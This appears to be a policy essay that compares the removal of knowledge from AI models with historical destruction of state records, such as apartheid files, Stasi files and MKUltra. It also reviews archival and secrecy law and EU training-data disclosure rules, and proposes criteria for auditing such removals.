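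Some records survived because officials followed older rules or ignored the new ones. Three police offices kept lists of the files they had sent away for destruction, although their instructions were to destroy the lists too. Investigators found eleven back-up tapes of a police database and confirmed that seven were readable. The prison service still had the files of Nelson Mandela and other political prisoners, in excellent condition.

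The public first learned of the destruction in 1991, when it emerged that the intelligence service had destroyed a recording of a meeting between Mandela and President P. W. Botha. In 1993 a junior employee of the State Archives Service reportedly leaked Mostert's circular to the press and then to Brian Currin, a human rights lawyer, because the director of the service had failed to act. Currin went to court and obtained a settlement, but the destruction continued. In November 1996, despite two official bans, the new government's intelligence agency was still destroying records from the former "homelands", the territories apartheid had set aside for Black South Africans.

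Between 1960 and 1989, the archives service investigated many unauthorised losses of records and never identified a sinister motive. Throughout that period, the security services routinely destroyed classified papers without the archivists' knowledge. Even a long series of audits that finds no wrongdoing is weak evidence if the auditors never inspect the relevant office.

### Stasi files

On 6 November 1989, three days before the Berlin Wall opened, East Germany's minister for state security, Erich Mielke, ordered local offices of the Stasi, the secret police, to thin out their files. A German-language publication by the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archive, quotes his order to reduce the stock of official regulations and instructions. He also told the local offices to move files to regional headquarters, which were easier to defend. According to Stasi-Mediathek's *Weisung des Ministers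 zur Aktenreduzierung in den Kreis- und Objektdienststellen*, the Stasi could no longer rule out that crowds would storm its offices.

The order led to a wave of shredding, pulping and burning. According to the Bundesarchiv's *The reconstruction of torn documents*, the destruction orders were meant to erase traces of unlawful actions and information about people's identities. Staff also destroyed everyday records. Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Informationen zur Vernichtung von Unterlagen* lists handwritten notes from Leipzig, dated 30 November 1989, about the destruction of training material. An investigator who found only those notes could easily mistake the whole operation for routine disposal of files.

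Rumours spread, and on 4 December a Stasi employee spoke about the destruction of files on East German radio. That day and the next, citizens occupied Stasi offices around the country. According to Stasi-Mediathek, they demanded to look inside furnaces, ash bins, car boots and staff briefcases. They saved a large part of the archive, including the central card indexes of people and aliases described in BStU's *About the archives*. They also found some 16,000 bags of torn paper that staff had not had time to burn, from which archivists have since reassembled about 1.7 million pages by hand.

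More Stasi documents were destroyed in the first half of 1990, this time with the approval of the interim government and the Round Table, a forum where the opposition negotiated with the old regime. So approval from a regime's opponents doesn't guarantee that destroying records is harmless.

### The CIA's MKUltra files

MKUltra was a CIA programme, begun in 1953, that studied drugs and other ways of controlling people's behaviour. Its researchers gave LSD to some people without their knowledge. In January 1973, shortly before leaving office, CIA director Richard Helms had the programme's files destroyed. He later told Senate investigators that the programme was over and that outsiders who had helped should not have to face questions or embarrassment.

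Official inquiries established in 1975 that the CIA had destroyed its MKUltra files. In 1977, an employee answering a freedom of information request found seven boxes of surviving papers in a records centre. They were mostly financial, and the budget section had stored them separately, so the people who destroyed the main files missed them, as did the officials who searched on the Senate's behalf in 1975. Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, told the Senate that the CIA had identified 149 subprojects from the papers. They showed whom the CIA had paid and roughly what for, but didn't contain the full results of the experiments.

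### Classified papers at USAID

In early 2025 the Trump administration was dismantling USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, and unions and contractors were fighting this in court. In March the agency's acting executive secretary, Erica Carr, emailed staff instructions for clearing out classified safes and personnel documents at its headquarters. She told them to shred as many documents as possible and to use burn bags when the shredder was unavailable. The email became public almost immediately.

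Unions asked a federal court to intervene, because the papers might be evidence in the pending cases and federal law restricts the destruction of government records. The government replied that another agency was moving into the building. Carr said in a sworn declaration that the papers were copies from other agencies, or documents based on classified originals that other agencies kept, and that they had nothing to do with the litigation. A White House spokeswoman said the originals were still on classified computer systems. The government promised not to destroy more papers without giving notice.

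This case is much less clear than the others. The email doesn't mention embarrassment, and people do empty safes when they leave a building. But the timing was bad, and a court can check the claim about originals only if somebody listed the papers before shredding them.

### What gave the destruction away

The most direct sign was an instruction that named embarrassment as a reason for destroying records. In a model developer's records, the counterpart would be a filter specification, a guide for human labellers, or the prompt given to a language model that scores documents for removal. A prompt to flag texts with usable steps for making a pathogen suggests a safety motive, but a prompt to flag texts that harm the reputation of the armed forces does not. The South African documents show why an auditor needs the internal version. The cabinet's guidelines disclaimed embarrassment as a motive,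 but the intelligence service's guidelines included it.

Missing records were easier to identify when a register of them survived. Anderson could describe the missing boxes because an old chronology gave their number, and South African police offices had lists of files that no longer existed. A developer could keep a similar list, called a manifest, of every document in each version of the training data, usually with a short fingerprint calculated from each document's text. Comparing the manifests from before and after filtering would show exactly which documents had been removed. But the British dummy files were meant to prevent this kind of discovery, and a developer could likewise rewrite the manifest after removing documents. To detect this, an outside body would need its own copy of the original manifest, or at least a fingerprint of it.

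The extent of the gap in British Guiana's records is disputed. History Workshop complains that detailed lists of the destroyed colonial files are not public, and finds it implausible that no sensitive files from the colony reached Hanslope Park, given that British troops overthrew its elected government in 1953. The National Archives catalogue lists British Guiana among the collection's territories, so it holds at least some files from there.

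A destruction certificate records what an official destroyed, when, and on whose authority. South Africa's intelligence service seldom prepared the certificates that its own rules required, and the army mostly failed to produce them for its 1993 destruction. For a model, the equivalent would be a signed log of each removal, with the forget set and the names of the people who requested and approved it. A missing log is suspicious if the developer normally keeps one, but a complete log doesn't show that the removal was justified. The South African prison service prepared proper certificates for the classified records it destroyed, but its reason for destroying them was bad. It was following Mostert's circular, whose legality the archives service disputed.

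Cover-ups often fail because copies survive elsewhere. The attorney-general's memo was in London, and the MKUltra accounts were in the wrong storeroom. An auditor of an AI model can likewise look for evidence in earlier checkpoints, mirrors of a dataset and models built from an older version. Accounting records can also help, because an unlearning run uses computing time and may appear in a job scheduler's log or a cloud provider's bill even after the developer has deleted the forget set.

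Copies help most when different people control them. Suppose ten offices each have a copy of a document and each independently destroys it with probability 0.9. The chance that none survives is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

Suppose ten developers train models on the same public dataset, and the dataset's filter has a 0.9 probability of dropping every text about an event. The chance that all ten models miss the event is still about 0.9, because they all depend on the same filter. Agreement among ten models can therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten archives.

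Officials also justify destroying records by saying that copies exist, a claim that should be checked each time. The National Archives relied on it in 2007 when it approved the destruction of the Hanslope Park files, and the claim was wrong for at least some of them. Carleton University's *Operation Legacy* describes a document suggesting that officials could destroy certain records in British Guiana because England had copies, but none of those copies has appeared among the released colonial files. A developer who defends removing knowledge from a model by saying that the facts are easy to find online is making the same kind of claim, and should be able to name the sources.

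Timing is the weakest of these signs by itself. Officials destroyed records before independence in the colonies, before an election in South Africa, and during an uprising in East Germany. A developer might remove a subject just before an outside audit, a court's deadline for disclosing documents, or a launch in a country whose government objects to the subject. But such timing can also be innocent, since safety teams do much of their work just before a launch, and USAID really was losing its building. It would help to know whether the developer also removed comparable but uncontested material in the same period. A launch deadline could plausibly explain the removal of a whole category of low-quality websites, but not the removal of only the reports of one massacre.

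Another sign that recurs in these cases is an argument that the rules don't apply to the material. South African state lawyers advised in 1991 that sensitive records were by their nature not "archives", so the law against destroying archives did not protect them. British archivists decided that the colonial files were not British public records, which kept the files out of the normal process of review and release for decades. Similarly, an AI developer whose "quality filter" drops survivors' testimony as badly written text could truthfully say that it has never removed any political content.

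The other sign is that somebody inside knew. A junior archivist leaked the South African circular, a Stasi employee went on the radio, and an employee saved the Hanslope Park files by objecting to an email. None of the formal checks worked as well. The 2006 assurance is also a warning about official statements, because people further removed from the files repeated it with increasing certainty. An auditor who reads that a model has lost no historical knowledge should ask who ran the test and what that person originally wrote.

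### Where the comparison breaks down

A destroyed file may have been the only source for what it recorded. From 1986 to 1991, the apartheid government secretly funded an intelligence service in KwaZulu, one of the homelands. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that none of the service's records had survived, and had to rely on the testimony of former operatives, whose knowledge may be lost when they die.

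Deleting an event from a model doesn't do this kind of damage, because the newspapers, books and court records the model learned from still exist, and another developer can train a model on them. The event is also much easier to restore. Archivists have spent decades piecing together the Stasi's torn paper, whereas anybody with the weights of an open model can train it on a few documents about a missing event. Erasing a massacre from a model is therefore less grave than burning an archive, and more like cutting an entry from an encyclopaedia.

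Surviving documents also give an inquiry more reliable evidence than a model can. McCombe had thousands of pages of official minutes and memoranda, with dates and authors. Even an uncensored model could not have replaced the documents at Hanslope Park, because its account of the same meetings would be a reconstruction from its training text, possibly with invented details.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that many people will consult only the model, so for them the archive might as well not exist. The Pew Research Center found some support for the first claim when it tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to Google results pages without an AI summary, but in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source linked in the summary itself in only 1% of those visits.

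These figures don't show that the summaries caused the whole difference, because Google may show them mainly for questions that a few sentences can answer. Most searches also have nothing to do with contested history, and a person who doesn't click today may still learn about a massacre from a teacher or a film. But given the 1% figure, if a summary leaves out who gave the order to shoot, hardly any of its readers will find out by following the links. This supports the reply as a claim about what the public knows, but it doesn't support the idea that the record itself has gone.

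The records cases suggest that the loss can still be serious when a document exists but a search doesn't find it, because the document is then useless to the person who asked about it. South Africa's intelligence service planned to remove references to its most sensitive operations from its electronic index, which would have made the papers hard to find even before anyone burned them. At Hanslope Park, file lists existed, but staff wrongly believed that nobody could search the collection, so they left it out of their searches.

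A poor answer from a chatbot also does less damage to a historian, who can go to the archive, than to people like the claimants in the Mau Mau case, who came from remote farming communities and spoke little or no English. Kenyan law banned Mau Mau organisations until 2003, which made it hard for the claimants even to discuss what had happened to them. McCombe records that they learned of a possible legal claim only when the Kenya Human Rights Commission contacted them, two of the survivors in 2006 and the third in 2008. By then the attorney-general's memo had been open to readers in London for about twenty years.

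## Rules that separate lawful destruction and secrecy from concealment

Governments lawfully destroy most of their records. According to the US National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Records Scheduling & Appraisal* (2020), around 3% are worth keeping forever. In 2018 the Archives held the equivalent of 12.5 billion pages on paper and other physical media. If that is very roughly 3% of what federal agencies have produced, the rest would be about 400 billion pages, most of it about routine tasks such as ordering supplies.

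Destroying records can also keep confidential details about private people from leaking, save money, and make the remaining records easier to search. AI developers likewise discard a lot of text for ordinary reasons, such as duplication. A burnt file or a document missing from a training set is therefore weak evidence of concealment until someone checks how the decision was made.

### How archivists decide what to destroy

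Archivists call the decision to keep or destroy records appraisal. In the United States, an agency first drafts a records schedule, which lists the kinds of records it holds. For each kind, the schedule gives either a date for transfer to the National Archives or a minimum period after which the agency may destroy the records. According to the US National Archives' *Records Scheduling*, an appraiser then reviews the draft, the public can comment on any proposed destruction, and the Archivist of the United States, who heads the institution, has the final say. Until the schedule is approved, the agency must treat the records as permanent, and destroying them is unlawful.

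A retention schedule covers kinds of records, including records that nobody has written yet. If, long before a massacre, a police force was already destroying routine patrol logs after ten years, it can't have adopted that rule to hide the massacre. By contrast, the officials who stamped colonial files with a red W chose each file for its contents. An auditor can apply the same test to a training-data filter by checking whether the rule existed before anyone objected to the event and whether it treats comparable texts alike.

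A general category can still include contentious records, so public comment matters. Archival Outlook (2020), the magazine of the Society of American Archivists, published a reply to claims that the National Archives would let the Interior Department delete files on endangered species, offshore drilling inspections and drinking water. According to the reply, the proposed schedule was still under public review and nobody had made a final decision. Critics could object before then because the agency had to publish its plan.

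When the retention period ends, an official destroys the records and, under good practice, signs a destruction certificate. A historian who can't find a file can then learn that it existed and which rule allowed its destruction. Under Queen's University's *Code of Ethics*, archivists who remove records from their collection should try to offer them to other repositories before destroying them, and should document their decisions.

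The information that makes a sensitive record dangerous today may also make it valuable later, so it is often better for an archive to close the record to readers for a fixed number of years than to destroy it. If the archive is secure, this protects an informant about as well as burning the file would, and historians can eventually read it. The International Council on Archives, the profession's international body, prefers this approach. Under its *Code of Ethics for Archivists* (1996), archivists should protect privacy and national security "without destroying information", and any restrictions they accept should have a limited duration.

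An AI developer can do something similar by storing the dropped documents and an earlier checkpoint securely. The public model would still lack the knowledge, but an auditor could examine what the developer had removed.

### Archival codes and the duty to preserve memory

Under the council's code, archivists should also tell the reader if they temporarily take restricted documents out of a file. (The dummy files in the British colonies were meant to hide such removals.) They should keep a permanent record of their work, be able to justify it, and resist pressure from any source to conceal or distort facts. An older code of the Society of American Archivists prohibits destroying records "to conceal facts or distort evidence".

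These codes have little force of their own. The council's code depends on whether archives and professional associations are willing to apply it, and an archivist who refuses an order may lose their job.

The *Universal Declaration on Archives*, which the council adopted in 2010 and UNESCO endorsed in 2011, is broader and vaguer. Its supporters commit to working for archives that are authentic, reliable and, within legal limits, open to everyone. The declaration applies to private bodies as well as public ones, so it arguably covers an AI company's filter specifications and removal logs. But it has no rule about which records anyone may destroy, so it can't settle a dispute about a particular removal.

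The UN's principles against impunity deal directly with state crimes. *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights* (Orentlicher, 2005) revised them for the UN Commission on Human Rights as guidelines for states. Principle 14 calls for penalties to prevent anyone from removing, destroying, concealing or falsifying archives, especially to protect people who violated human rights. Under Principle 15, officials may not use the formalities for access to archives to censor.

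Principle 3, the duty to preserve memory, is more relevant to AI. It requires states to preserve evidence of violations and to "facilitate knowledge of those violations". Erasing a massacre from a model leaves the archives intact, so it doesn't breach the duty to preserve evidence. But a government that orders developers to remove every report of a massacre it committed is plainly obstructing knowledge of the massacre. The duty falls on states, so the principle's wording doesn't cover a company that removes the same reports on its own initiative, perhaps to stay in a market.

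Orentlicher also offers an alternative to deletion. Under Principle 17, people who dispute what a state archive says about them may add a reply. The archive keeps the original document, with a cross-reference to the reply, and must supply both together. A model could treat a contested event similarly, by giving the evidence and then reporting that the commander denies it.

### The right to erasure and its archiving exception

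The right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can require organizations to delete personal data. It doesn't apply where erasure would prevent or seriously impair archiving in the public interest or historical research. Article 89 requires safeguards for these uses, such as replacing names with codes where the work allows it.

If a retired commander asked a public archive to remove a court record that names him, the archive could probably refuse under the archiving exception. An AI developer would have more trouble relying on that exception, because the regulation's preamble refers to institutions with a legal duty to preserve records, but the developer might be able to invoke a separate exception for freedom of expression and information. The dead have no claim under the regulation, although individual countries may protect their data. A developer who cites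 the right to erasure when removing the names of a massacre's victims should therefore have to identify who held that right.

Even if the commander won against the developer, the court record would still be in the archive. The law can allow a name to disappear from one commercial system because it protects the archive, where historians would look for the name.

### How secrecy law handles dangerous information

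Secrecy law is the closest legal counterpart to removing hazardous knowledge from an AI model, because it withholds information on the ground that disclosure would cause harm. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the main US rules. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, published new procedures under it. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) describes these procedures.

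An official may classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories, such as the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. If there is significant doubt, the information should stay unclassified. The document must normally show who classified it, a brief reason, when the secrecy ends, and which portions are secret. If the secret part is small, the official should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that others can read the rest.

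Section 1.7 forbids classifying information, or keeping it classified, to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", to spare a person, organisation or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. A 1982 executive order had almost the same wording, so the ban has survived several changes of government. The ban is nearly the opposite of the Colonial Office's 1961 rule, which gave embarrassment to the British government as a reason for withholding papers.

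The order also sets time limits, which are easiest to see in an example. Suppose an American agency wrote a secret report on the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1979 and archivists judged it worth keeping permanently. Under the order's timetable, different passages would open at different times:

| Passage | After 25 years (end of 2004) | After 50 years (end of 2029) |
|---|---|---|
| The KGB confiscated the hospital records | Opens, unless an exemption applies | Normally opens |
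| The name of the informant who reported this | May stay closed | May stay closed |
| How to prepare anthrax for use as a weapon | May stay closed | Normally opens, unless it reveals a key design concept of such weapons |

The order therefore treats information about the weapon and information about the cover-up differently, even when both are in the same report. Anyone who wants to keep the whole report secret needs a reason for each part.

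The exemptions leave room for abuse, however. An agency may keep a record closed after 25 years if its release would seriously harm relations with another government. A report on a massacre committed by an ally might qualify, and keeping it secret would in practice spare the ally embarrassment. The ban in section 1.7 doesn't mention foreign governments.

Enforcement is also weak. People outside government can ask an agency to review a classified document and can appeal a refusal to a panel of officials. According to ISOO, that panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. People can also file an American freedom of information request. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* quotes the law as protecting only documents that are "in fact properly classified". But CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold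 unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) reports on a proposal to let the defense secretary withhold some sensitive records without classifying them.

Most secrecy decisions involve little new judgment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* gives the last government-wide figures, from 2017: 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones, in which somebody applied an earlier decision or a written guide. A training-data filter is similar, because a few people write a rule and a program applies it to millions of documents. Under Obama's order, a senior official must personally approve each classification guide in writing, so at least one person is answerable for a guide's mistakes when thousands of others repeat them.

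### Information that is already public

The comparison with secrecy law is limited because Obama's order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, while most of what AI developers remove comes from published papers and websites. The government couldn't classify an independent virologist's journal article just because a biothreat filter would drop it. The order also makes it hard for the government to restore secrecy to its own information after an authorised release. An agency head must approve the reclassification in writing, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

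A developer who leaves the article out of a training set is no more classifying it than a library that doesn't buy the journal. The article remains in the journal, so it seems too strong to say that developers are keeping secrets the state itself would not be allowed to keep. The order also covers harmless pieces that become dangerous together. An official may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional connection that meets the usual standards for classification. A model that combines a hundred published papers into a working method raises the same concern.

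This argument is much harder to use for keeping a massacre secret. Putting together the names of the dead, the unit's orders and the minister's denial may well reveal an additional connection, namely who was responsible, but section 1.7 rules that out as a reason for secrecy.

### The Tshwane Principles

The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, are stricter than the American order. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres drafted them in consultation with more than 500 experts. They draw on international law and court rulings but aren't law themselves. Under them, a government that wants to keep something secret must demonstrate a real and identifiable risk of significant harm, show that the risk outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and use the least restrictive means of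 protection. An independent body and the courts must be able to review the decision.

The definition of a legitimate security interest is particularly useful for AI because it covers impact as well as purpose, and an auditor can measure a removal's impact even though nobody can read its purpose from the model's weights. An interest fails if its "real purpose or primary impact" is to protect something unrelated to national security, such as officials who would be embarrassed, a political party, or the secrecy of human rights violations. Suppose a developer says that a removal targeted anthrax weapons, but the altered model still answers questions about preparing anthrax as well as before and can no longer answer who confiscated the hospital records. The primary impact is then on history, so the removal would fail the definition even if the developer had meant well.

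The principles do not let governments weigh secrecy against the public's right to know about state crimes. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *New Principles Address the Balance between National Security and the Public’s Right*, governments must always disclose information about serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The International Commission of Jurists' *New global principles on the right to information launched* likewise describes disclosure of gross violations as a rule without exceptions. According to a summary by the Open Society Justice Initiative, governments also should not keep secrets that prevent victims from getting a remedy. The Mau Mau claimants would have had a strong case under that rule.

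On any sensible reading, even an absolute rule protects the account of the crime in the trial record of a poison-gas programme and leaves room to withhold the instructions for making the gas.

The principles also allow a company to invoke national security only if a public authority responsible for national security authorises or confirms the claim. If this rule applied to AI, a developer couldn't justify a removal on national security grounds just by deciding that the subject was dangerous. The drafters were thinking of requests for information, not training data. The rule could also backfire in a country where the security service itself wants an event forgotten.

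### Six tests the rules have in common

Although these rules come from different fields, they ask similar things of anyone who destroys or withholds information:

| Test | US records schedules | Obama's order | Tshwane Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated reason or harm | The records have only temporary value | Damage that an official can describe | A real and identifiable risk of significant harm |
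| A narrow scope | Listed kinds of records | Marked portions of a document | The least restrictive means |
| A separate authority | The Archivist approves | Mostly lacking at first, since agencies classify their own information | An independent body |
| A record of the decision | An approved, published schedule | The official's name and reason on the document | The government must demonstrate the need |
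| A time limit | A minimum wait before destruction | Usually 25 years, with exemptions | Never indefinite |
| A chance to object | Public comment beforehand | Internal challenges, public requests and an appeals panel | Full review by the courts |

The rules for destruction and secrecy differ most in when scrutiny happens. Destroying a unique document can't be undone, so outside approval and public comment come first. A secret can be released later, so the American order lets an agency act alone at the start and relies on time limits and appeals to correct mistakes. Removing knowledge from a model is mostly like secrecy, because the source documents survive and the developer can put the knowledge into the next model. A mistaken removal is harder to correct in open-weight models, because people who have downloaded the old files may keep using them for years.

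The biothreat filter in *Deep Ignorance* is a reasonable safety removal to test. Its researchers named a serious harm and targeted technical knowledge related to it. The filter removed more than it needed to, including an article about an abandoned basketball tournament, but the researchers reported such mistakes. They also described the filter in a public paper and released models trained with and without it, which is more disclosure than most classified documents receive. However, the same people designed and approved the filter, and it has no expiry date or appeal process. These gaps matter little in a research project where anyone can compare the filtered and unfiltered models, but they would matter more in a commercial product that millions of people use and that has no unfiltered version.

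As an example of historical erasure, suppose an interior ministry tells a developer to drop all reports of a land dispute in which police shot and killed six villagers, saying the reports could cause unrest. Public order can be a lawful reason for secrecy, but under the Tshwane Principles a government that relies on it must meet at least the same standards as for national security. The ministry would have to show that the reports pose a real risk of significant harm that outweighs the public's interest in knowing about the shooting. Even if it showed this, its request would fail, because the killings may well be serious human rights violations and the ministry is responsible for the police who fired.

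This removal could be extremely narrow. Two local newspapers covered the shooting, so the ministry might need to remove only a few dozen articles, far fewer than the biothreat filter dropped. Narrowness therefore helps distinguish lawful removal from concealment only when it is judged against the stated harm. If the ministry were really concerned about unrest, it would probably object to calls for violence and accept articles that name the villagers.

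A careful ministry could also pass the formal tests by signing the order, limiting it to ten years but renewing it indefinitely, and opening an appeals office that rejects every appeal. The South African prison service produced proper certificates for records it destroyed on a bad instruction. The formal tests mainly catch careless or secretive officials. A determined censor will find it hardest to satisfy the ban on concealing wrongdoing and the need for approval from somebody the censor doesn't control.

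### Silences that nobody ordered

All these rules apply to a decision to destroy or withhold a record. Two well-known critics argue that power shapes history long before such a decision. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian-born anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter history at four points: when people create sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide afterwards what was important. His main example was the Haitian Revolution of 1791 to 1804, in which enslaved people defeated their rulers and founded a state. Many Europeans at the time found this almost unthinkable, and later historians often played it down even though it was documented.

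Verne Harris, a South African archivist who worked on the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's investigation of destroyed records, made a similar argument about archives in *The Archival Sliver* (2002). Even a complete set of records would show only a small part of a country's experience. Officials lose or destroy many of them, and archivists then keep only a fraction of the remainder. With invented numbers, if one event in ten leaves a record, half of those records survive and archivists keep 3% of the survivors, the archive covers

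$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.03 = 0.0015,$$

or about one event in 670. The selection isn't random either, because offices write down what they need and archivists choose what their institution considers valuable.

This view is hard to reconcile with how archivists have traditionally seen themselves. The US National Archives' *The Archivist's Code* (1955) described the appraiser as "the agent of future generations", whose professionalism is measured by his wisdom and impartiality. Future generations can't tell appraisers what to keep, so in practice appraisers follow the values of their own time and employer. The US National Archives looks for evidence of important policies, foreign relations and national defense, and also of federal programmes' significant effects on individuals and communities, but someone still has to decide which effects were significant.

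AI training data goes through the same stages. The six villagers' neighbours may never have written anything down, the newspapers may not have put their old issues online, and a filter trained to recognise good English prose may reject a translated witness statement. The model could end up with no information about the shooting even though nobody wanted to hide it and every decision passed all six tests.

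The critics are right that a model can pass the tests and still give an incomplete or unfair account of history. A developer should not be able to answer a complaint about missing history just by producing an approved filter specification. People from the affected community may notice a gap that the people who wrote the specification never considered, which is a good reason to let outsiders comment before a filter runs as well as appeal afterwards.

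But even if every archive reflects power, that doesn't excuse a censor. Failing to collect the villagers' story is different from ordering its removal because it incriminates the police, so the ministry can't defend its order to drop the reports as just another act of appraisal. Harris didn't conclude that such orders were ordinary appraisal, and spent years documenting how the apartheid state had destroyed its files. The rules are still useful for the narrower job of finding out who removed something and whether the stated reason is valid. They can't help with an event that never reached a newspaper, an archive or a training set.

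## Criteria and safeguards for auditing removals

No regulator seems to require developers to check what historical knowledge a model loses when they remove hazardous knowledge from it. But the European Union requires some of the paperwork that such a check would need, and researchers have tried several of the tests. A full audit would add some new steps. It should start before the removal, with the developer writing down the removal's purpose, because a developer who does this afterwards can choose a purpose that fits the results.

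### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a recent law called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. The AI Office can request documents and access to a model, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

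Every provider must publish a summary of what it trained the model on, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form's section on removed material covers only content illegal under EU law, such as terrorist content, and excludes data selection practices. Reports of a massacre are normally legal, so a provider who removed all of them could complete that section truthfully without mentioning the removal. A provider who used only part of a large public dataset must give its general approach to choosing that part, but a phrase like "quality filtering" might meet this requirement.

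Providers must list the web domains that supplied the most text, normally the top 10% by size. Two local newspapers probably wouldn't make the list. The Commission recommends that, on request, providers tell people with a legitimate interest whether they used content from an unlisted domain. A newspaper could ask about its own articles, but the provider could decline to answer. The AI Office won't check whether a provider used a particular text.

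OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and lists measures that OpenAI "may" use against illegal content, such as keyword rules and classifiers. It doesn't identify the subjects the safety filter targeted, so a reader can't tell whether the filter removed only weapons protocols or also accounts of weapons programmes.

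Many summaries were late or vague. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in January 2026. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grades the summaries, had counted 80 and listed another 46 models that appeared to need one. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both. The best grades went mostly to smaller developers of open models.

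AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version they used. This omission matters a lot for history because, without the version, an outsider can't look up which pages were available to the model. None of the summaries assessed by then listed the specific websites the provider had crawled.

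Regulators can see more than the public. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and OpenAI and other developers have signed it. Under its transparency chapter, providers record how they selected and cleaned their data, how they looked for unsuitable sources, and why they made their main design choices. They must keep old versions of this record for ten years after a model's launch. The recommended length for each answer is 200 to 400 words, which is enough to mention that a filter for some subject existed but far too little to list what it removed. The AI Office sees most of this only if it asks, and must keep it confidential.

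Under the code's safety chapter, the European Commission expects developers of the most capable models to submit a report before launch. The report should justify the developer's view of the risks, describe every safety measure and its limitations, and list the topics the model is meant to refuse. Data filtering counts as a safety measure. An auditor could compare the list of topics with the model's actual refusals.

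California also has a training-data law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes the law for not requiring developers to disclose whether their datasets contain information about biological weapons, or what steps they took to filter it.

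### Before the removal

Before removing a model's knowledge of how to turn anthrax into a weapon, for example, a developer should give an outside auditor a written statement of purpose, a hazard assessment, a description of the forget set, and a control set of questions about related history.

The purpose should be specific enough to test whether the removal achieved it. "The model should no longer help anyone prepare or release anthrax" meets this standard, but "the model should be safer" does not. The document should also name the people who requested, approved and will carry out the removal. Marino and colleagues warn that malicious parties can submit fake deletion requests. For example, a government that wants to hide a massacre might submit a privacy request in the name of the victims' families, so the developer should check who is behind the request.

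The hazard assessment should explain what harm the knowledge could cause and how much the model adds to what a person could find without it. This part has the closest existing counterpart, since signatories of the EU code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would stop holding. An auditor could use the same idea for removals. For example, if a developer removes a technique because it is hard to find, that reason would no longer apply once a textbook published it.

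The description of the forget set should give its size, sources, languages and selection rule. The auditor also needs to read some of the documents. If a censor has hidden 50 articles about a state crime among 10,000 microbiology papers, and the auditor reads 200 documents chosen at random, the chance of missing every article is about

$$\left(1-\frac{200}{10{,}050}\right)^{50}\approx 0.37.$$

If the auditor reads 600 documents, the chance falls to about 5%. Searching the whole set for the names of people and places takes less effort, but works only if the auditor can guess which names to look for.

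The control set, which is entirely a proposal, would contain questions that the removal should not affect, such as who took the hospital records in Sverdlovsk and how investigators ruled out tainted meat. People outside the safety team should write the questions, including historians and, where possible, people from the places concerned. The auditor should keep some questions secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass.

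The developer and the auditor should agree on pass marks before they see any results, as Gulati and Wunder did for their main experiments. Otherwise a developer who finds that the model has lost ten points on nearby history may decide that ten points is acceptable.

### After the removal

Scores can change for reasons unrelated to the removal, so an auditor first needs to know how much they normally vary. Gulati and Wunder measured this by training models on 200 new records without deleting anything. On one dataset, this routine update changed the models' loss on the forget set (the records chosen for deletion) by 13% as much as retraining without those records would have. On another dataset, the figure was 6%. An auditor should also test a copy of the model that has had only an ordinary update, and count only drops in score beyond that copy's.

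Next, the auditor asks the old and new versions of the model the same questions about the hazard, nearby history, and history unrelated to the hazard. The auditor should ask each question more than once and in several languages, always including the language of the country where the event happened. The auditor should also keep the results for each language separate. If a model scores 80% in four other languages and 20% in that country's language, the average of 68% hides a large loss for the people most likely to care about the event.

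Each answer falls into one of four groups:

- **Correct:** the answer gives the fact. It may also report that somebody disputes it.
- **Refusal:** the model declines to discuss the question.
- **Omission:** the model discusses the subject but leaves out the fact, or replies that it doesn't know.
- **False account:** the model gives a wrong version, such as an official denial that the evidence contradicts.

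If the answers about history have got worse, the auditor can use probes and relearning tests to find out whether the knowledge is gone or hidden. If the answers are fine but the auditor is still suspicious, they can search for unknown targets, in case the questions missed a subject.

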